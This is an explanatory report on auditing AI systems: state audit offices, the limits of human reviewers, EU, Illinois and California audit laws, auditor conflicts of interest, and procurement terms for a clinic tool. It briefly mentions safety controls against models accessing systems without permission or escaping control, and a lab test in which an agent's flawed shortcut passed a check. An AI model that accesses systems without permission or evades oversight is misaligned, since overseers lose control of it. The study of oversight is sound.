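Three of the nine algorithms met the basic requirements. The police did not check for bias in the system they used to predict where and when crime was likely. The office responsible for identity documents could not itself verify whether its software correctly judged the quality of passport photographs, because it had outsourced the work. If the software rejected photographs of people with darker skin more often, the office might learn of it only from complaints.

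The nine algorithms included simple rules as well as machine learning, and the auditors chose them partly for their effect on citizens. Because they were not a random sample, the two-thirds failure rate cannot be generalized to all Dutch government algorithms. The audit mainly examined whether agencies had suitable controls, so an algorithm that met the criteria could still be inaccurate. For example, a benefits office could document its responsibilities and protect its data but still refuse 10% of eligible families because of a wrong rule.

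In 2024 the same court asked 70 Dutch public organisations which AI systems they used or were testing. They reported 433, of which only about 5%, or some 22 systems, were in the public algorithm register. For more than half of the systems in use, the organisations had not assessed the risks. The survey relied on the organisations' own answers, so it would miss any system they had forgotten or did not consider to be AI. The gaps in the register are a basic obstacle to outside checks, because people can't ask for an audit of a system they don't know exists.

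Audit offices outside the richest countries have examined automated systems too. India's Comptroller and Auditor General reviewed Aadhaar, the national identity system, in a report presented to parliament in April 2022. Aadhaar's software compares each applicant's fingerprints and irises with those of people already enrolled, to stop anyone from getting two identity numbers. The auditors reported that the authority in charge had cancelled more than 475,000 duplicate numbers by November 2019.

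That is about 0.04% of the roughly 1.2 billion numbers issued by then, but it counts only the duplicates that someone found. It also excludes the opposite mistake, where the software wrongly matched a new applicant with someone else. A person refused a number for that reason could lose access to food rations.

Of the public bodies described here, audit offices probably come closest to having the independence, access and freedom to publish that a reviewer needs. Their skill varies, because examining a neural network takes different training from examining accounts. Most cannot order a ministry to switch off an algorithm, so they depend on parliament, courts or the press to act on their findings. Their audits also usually come late. An annual audit may be enough for a slow change in a poverty model, but not for a faulty update that cuts off thousands of families in a week.

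### The limits of a reviewer inside the agency

Agencies often respond to these delays by having an employee approve each AI output. The employee is there every day and can, in principle, stop a mistake before it harms anyone. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study from the research institute Data & Society, explains why this often fails. Passi and Singh studied human oversight of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, and observed a biology laboratory that tests them.

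In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer was within the permitted margin and the agent would have passed. The researchers found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

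A supervisor who checks only the final figure from a population map could miss a flaw in how it was produced. If a model copies one village's household size to every village in a district, its total may look right for that district but be badly wrong for the next one. But inspecting the steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents, producing a record of 7,230 words. An official who had to read that much for every decision would work faster without the system.

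Some errors also look normal at every step. The laboratory's data passed between two programming languages, one of which starts counting at zero and the other at one. An agent that overlooked this difference could attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the program would still run without an error and produce a plausible graph. A similar mistake in an aid programme could match each family with the wrong row of survey data.

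Passi and Singh argue that a supervisor can intervene effectively only if she understands what the system can do, sees what it is doing and has real control over it. A pause button is little help to a supervisor who cannot tell when to use it, but developers tend to provide one, or an approval prompt, because these are easier to build than a usable account of the system's work.

More reliable systems can be harder to supervise because people stop expecting mistakes. Suppose a clerk reviews 200 recommendations in a seven-hour day, about two minutes each, and 98% of them are right. If she approves everything, she will make only four mistakes a day, and her record will look excellent. Rejecting a recommendation means extra work and perhaps an argument with her manager, so she has little reason to look for the four that are wrong.

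When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the clerk because she approved the decision. Passi and Singh describe such supervisors as "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that others caused. The arrangement may therefore protect the agency more than the family that lost its benefits.

The evidence comes from scientists working with AI agents. It includes no comparison of internal and external reviewers and no study of a public agency. Scientists checking an experiment have more time and expertise than most benefits clerks, so the problems may be worse in a busy office. But a clerk deciding whether one family qualifies for aid has a simpler record to inspect than the log of a multi-agent system.

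An internal reviewer works for the organisation that produced the output and seldom has the right to publish her concerns. Better screens and more time would help her find errors but would not change either fact. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who can halt a system and who can demand an independent review, and make access to its records a condition of adopting it. An agency could also let the reviewer report a suspected fault directly to the state audit office, which could then examine a random sample of decisions without her manager's permission.

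## Audit laws and private auditors of AI

State audit offices mostly examine public bodies, so they seldom audit the companies that build AI systems. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to rely on private auditors to check these companies, or on the companies' own assessments. A country with little data mainly needs to know whether each scheme requires someone to test outputs against independent data, or only to examine documents and procedures. A system can pass an examination of procedures, such as the Dutch review of nine algorithms, and still give wrong answers.

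### The European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring a test of outputs. It covers "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The provider must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state that level in the instructions, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also suit the system's intended location, so a company selling a benefits model for rural Romania would struggle to justify testing it only in Lisbon.

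However, the provider chooses the test data, and the Act sets no minimum accuracy. For most high-risk uses outside biometrics, the provider also assesses its own compliance. Where an outside body must do the assessment, it can run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias's 2026 report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, classes the Act's assessments as procedural, meaning that they examine whether an organisation took the required steps. The duty to use representative data is hardest to meet where data is scarce, because a provider needs a recent survey or census to show that its test data is representative.

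These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives both dates.

### Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first of three states with similar laws on advanced AI to require annual independent audits. The other two, California and New York, do not require them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Their audits start in 2028.

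The auditor checks whether the company has published a plan for managing catastrophic risk, whether it follows the plan, and whether it reports on each new model. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

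Companies still have to explain how they test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. These tests examine outputs, but they don't check whether ordinary answers are correct. A company could pass its audit even if its chatbot got the infant mortality rate wrong for every state in Nigeria. It must list the languages each model supports, but it can list Yorùbá without publishing how accurate the model is in that language.

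### California

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Companies don't have to hire these auditors, but the law gives them some reason to. If someone sues over harm, an audit that follows a recognised standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

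*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law the first of its kind in the nation. But *HB 797* (2026), from the bill tracker Legilist, lists a similar framework in Virginia as enacted in April.

An earlier draft of SB 813 defined an audit as a check of the AI system or model itself, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. In the final version, an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A designated organisation may still test outputs if a client asks, but the law does not require anyone to ask.

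The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before they can sell an audit of this kind in California. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they must describe any material gaps in the evidence available to them. This could help a buyer abroad, who might learn that a company had tested its tool only in cities. But auditors give the report to the audited company, and the law does not require the company to publish it.

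### The White House accord

Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the controls are meant to detect dangers such as chemical threats and models that access computer systems without permission. They do not address whether a model's population estimates are right.

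In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could therefore start work before there are agreed standards to audit against. The companies also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The White House's list of milestones includes no date for publishing the auditors' findings.

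### When the audited company pays

Under all the American schemes, the audited company can choose and pay its auditor. California's SB 813 and Illinois both prohibit payments that depend on the audit's result, and Illinois also bars the company and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. But a company that dislikes a report can pay for it in full and hire a different auditor the next year.

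Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a client it expects to keep for ten years. If an honest, critical report would lose the client, it would cost the auditor $2 million. Making auditors liable for the harm they overlook could give them a reason to report faults, but only if the damages they expect to pay exceed the profit they would lose. If the auditor ignores a fault and has a 5% chance of later paying victims $10 million, its expected loss is only $500,000. Victims of a faulty aid model would also have to discover the error and prove that a better audit would have prevented it, so the real chance of paying might be far below 5%.

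The hope of a job with the audited company can also influence an auditor. AB 1405 bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting work there during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but the final text omits this.

The strongest evidence on how to reduce the conflict comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of factories. Auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and another team repeated some of their measurements. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles,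 when the true share was 59%. The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by 80%, and the factories also polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A central fund would probably achieve little if companies still chose their auditors, since auditors would still have to please the company to be rehired. Random assignment removes that pressure but requires enough competent auditors. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much as the central fund or random assignment, because an auditor who invents a reading risks being caught when someone else takes it again. AI audits that examine only documents have no equivalent to these repeat measurements.

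Licensing gives a dishonest auditor more to lose, because the state can revoke the licence. California will be able to suspend a designated organisation for misrepresentation or conflicts of interest, and remove an auditor from its register for breaking the rules. Registration is weaker than a licence. Auditors must describe their methods and employ competent staff, but they need not pass an examination, and the state declares that registration is not an endorsement. Even a strict licence would leave the audited company free to choose the most lenient licensed auditor.

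### Countries with few auditors

Random assignment is hard in a country where only two or three teams can test an AI system. Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America and Asia about the obstacles to AI assurance, a broad term for assessing whether a system is trustworthy and telling others the result. The practitioners described shortages of money, skills and computing power. Certification bodies often lack staff who understand AI standards, and trained people leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Early public funding for AI safety was about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, while the United States gave its AI safety institute $82 million in 2025.

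Computing power may be a smaller obstacle than these practitioners suggest, at least for testing a single tool. Dias cites a Stanford University project that spent $38,001 on access to commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of processor time to compare 30 general-purpose models in 42 situations. Testing one crop model on 300 fields needs little computing, and most of the money goes on measuring the harvests.

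Language adds costs that a richer country might not face. A common English-language test of chatbot bias does not cover caste, a major source of discrimination in India. Before researchers could test a model, they had to check and rewrite the questions, translate them into seven Indian languages, have people verify the translations and develop new ways of scoring the answers.

Privacy law can also make testing harder. A research organisation in Kenya used costly techniques that keep personal data on local devices, because Kenyan law and other countries' restrictions on moving data abroad ruled out simpler methods. Dias argues that removing names and other identifying details could have protected people just as well for a fraction of the cost. That may be true of some data, but not of phone records like those used in Togo.

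Few companies in these countries have a commercial reason to buy an audit. One interviewee told Dias that most companies that buy one have foreign clients and are responding to rules such as the EU AI Act. If so, the EU's delay may also reduce demand for auditors in Nairobi or Jakarta. Governments may hesitate to pass similar laws, since the EU's rules provoked threats of tariffs and a country that depends on foreign aid is less able to resist them. For the poorest governments, hunger and armed conflict are also more urgent.

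Dias recommends that governments first identify the AI risks that matter most in their country, then choose suitable tests, train people, set criteria and share resources with other countries. They can adapt free tests instead of building their own. The Indian group Tattle, for example, brought together social workers, journalists and other Hindi speakers to write more than 1,001 prompts about hate speech and sex crimes. Dias also warns that strict professional standards could drive local auditors out of business, because many lack internationally recognised qualifications. Strict licensing could therefore leave a country dependent on foreign firms that know little about the country.

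Dias suggests that countries may prioritise checking organisations' practices and auditors' expertise where testing is difficult. This is affordable, but countries that lack reference data would then be relying on the kind of check least likely to reveal a wrong estimate. Auditors can make a procedural check more useful by asking whether the company tested its tool on people like those it will serve. They can find the answer in the company's records, and if it did not, spending scarce money on a local test would be justified.

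International projects could supply some of the missing expertise. In 2025 Singapore paired 17 organisations that use AI with 16 specialist testers from nine locations, including other Southeast Asian countries. The project found that tests have to suit the use, since a clinic can tolerate far fewer errors than a customer-service chatbot. The Independent AI Evaluation Foundation launched in September 2026 at an event that UNICEF hosted with the UN Human Rights Office and the non-profit Humane Intelligence. UNICEF's *Putting children at the centre of independent AI evaluation* (2026) explains that most tests were not designed with children in mind, and that new ones should allow for differences in age, language and culture. The UN is also setting up a Global Fund for AI, which Dias thinks should support assurance. If the fund paid for tests directly, auditors in poor countries would depend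 less on the companies they examine.

### A clinic tool with no local test set

Suppose a company has a tool that detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays. In the company's tests at several European hospitals, the tool identified 92% of patients with the disease and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. A health ministry elsewhere buys it for rural clinics but has no local X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. The clinics use portable X-ray machines, and more of their patients have HIV, which can change how tuberculosis looks on an X-ray.

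The tool turns out to recognise only 70% of cases there. If the clinics screen 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 have tuberculosis, it will miss 600 of them instead of the 160 that the European results would suggest. None of the four schemes would give the ministry that figure:

| Scheme | What the ministry could learn about the tool |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Its accuracy in the company's own tests and its intended setting, if the company also sells it in the EU as a high-risk system |
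| Illinois | Nothing about its accuracy |
| California | Gaps in the evidence about the company's controls, if it bought an audit and shares the report |
| White House accord | Nothing about its accuracy |

The EU documents would be the most useful, because if they listed only European hospitals, a ministry would know that nobody had tested the tool in clinics like its own. It still would not know how much worse the tool performs there.

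The Illinois law probably would not cover the tool because its developer is too small. Even a large developer's audit would not cover the missed cases. These cases could easily cause more than 50 deaths, the law's threshold for a catastrophe, but the deaths must come from a single incident involving a weapon, an unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or a model that escapes control.

### What a purchase contract could demand

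A ministry can demand better evidence without a new law by refusing to buy tools that lack it. Before signing a contract, it could ask for the one-page summary that Pant and colleagues designed for procurement committees, which records whether the evidence comes from a laboratory, a pilot or several sites. For tools that screen images, Pant and colleagues also want companies to publish how often staff fail to get a usable image, how many sick patients the tool misses at the chosen threshold, and how well it works at outside sites.

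The contract could then require a local random sample. Testing 300 random patients would not be enough, because only about six of them would have tuberculosis. The clinics will already give a laboratory test to everyone the tool flags, so the ministry mainly needs to know how many people with tuberculosis are among the roughly 89,000 the tool clears. The ministry could pick 3,000 of these at random and give them the laboratory test too. About five would have tuberculosis if the tool works as well as it did in Europe, and about 20 if it recognises only 70% of cases.

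The contract could count 12 or more missed cases in the sample as a failure. A tool as good as the European tests suggested would then fail by chance about 1% of the time, and one that recognised 70% of cases would pass about 2% of the time. At $10 a test, the sample would cost $30,000, or 2% of a contract worth $1.5 million. The ministry could hold back that money from the price, so that the company helps to fund the audit, and choose the testers itself. If the ministry plans to reuse the sampled X-rays, it should keep them from the company.

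To draw such a sample, the ministry needs access to the tool's logs, including each patient's score, the threshold, the software version and the clinic. The logs should also include patients whose images the tool rejected as unreadable, because a sample of cleared patients will miss them. Results for one version may not apply to the next, so the company should have to announce updates and allow the ministry to repeat the test.

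A right to suspend the tool makes the test result matter. Pant and colleagues recommend that developers document what would cause them to switch a system off, and the contract could use the limit of 12 missed cases as that trigger. It should also let the ministry stop paying while the tool is suspended, or officials will have a financial reason to keep a bad tool running. The clinics need another way to screen patients during a suspension, such as a symptom questionnaire. The ministry should also insist on the right to publish the test result, so that other buyers learn of it.

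A small country may be unable to get these terms from a large company. Ministries from several countries could negotiate together and share a contract and a method, but each country would still need its own sample. A donor that pays for the tool could also make the terms a condition of its funding.

A contract also helps only if the buyer is willing to enforce it. A minister who has praised the tool in public may not want to order the test, and then only an outside body, such as the state audit office, is likely to ask why. Free tools have no purchase contract, so if a nurse asks a public chatbot for a drug dose, the ministry has no right to see the logs and may never learn that she asked.
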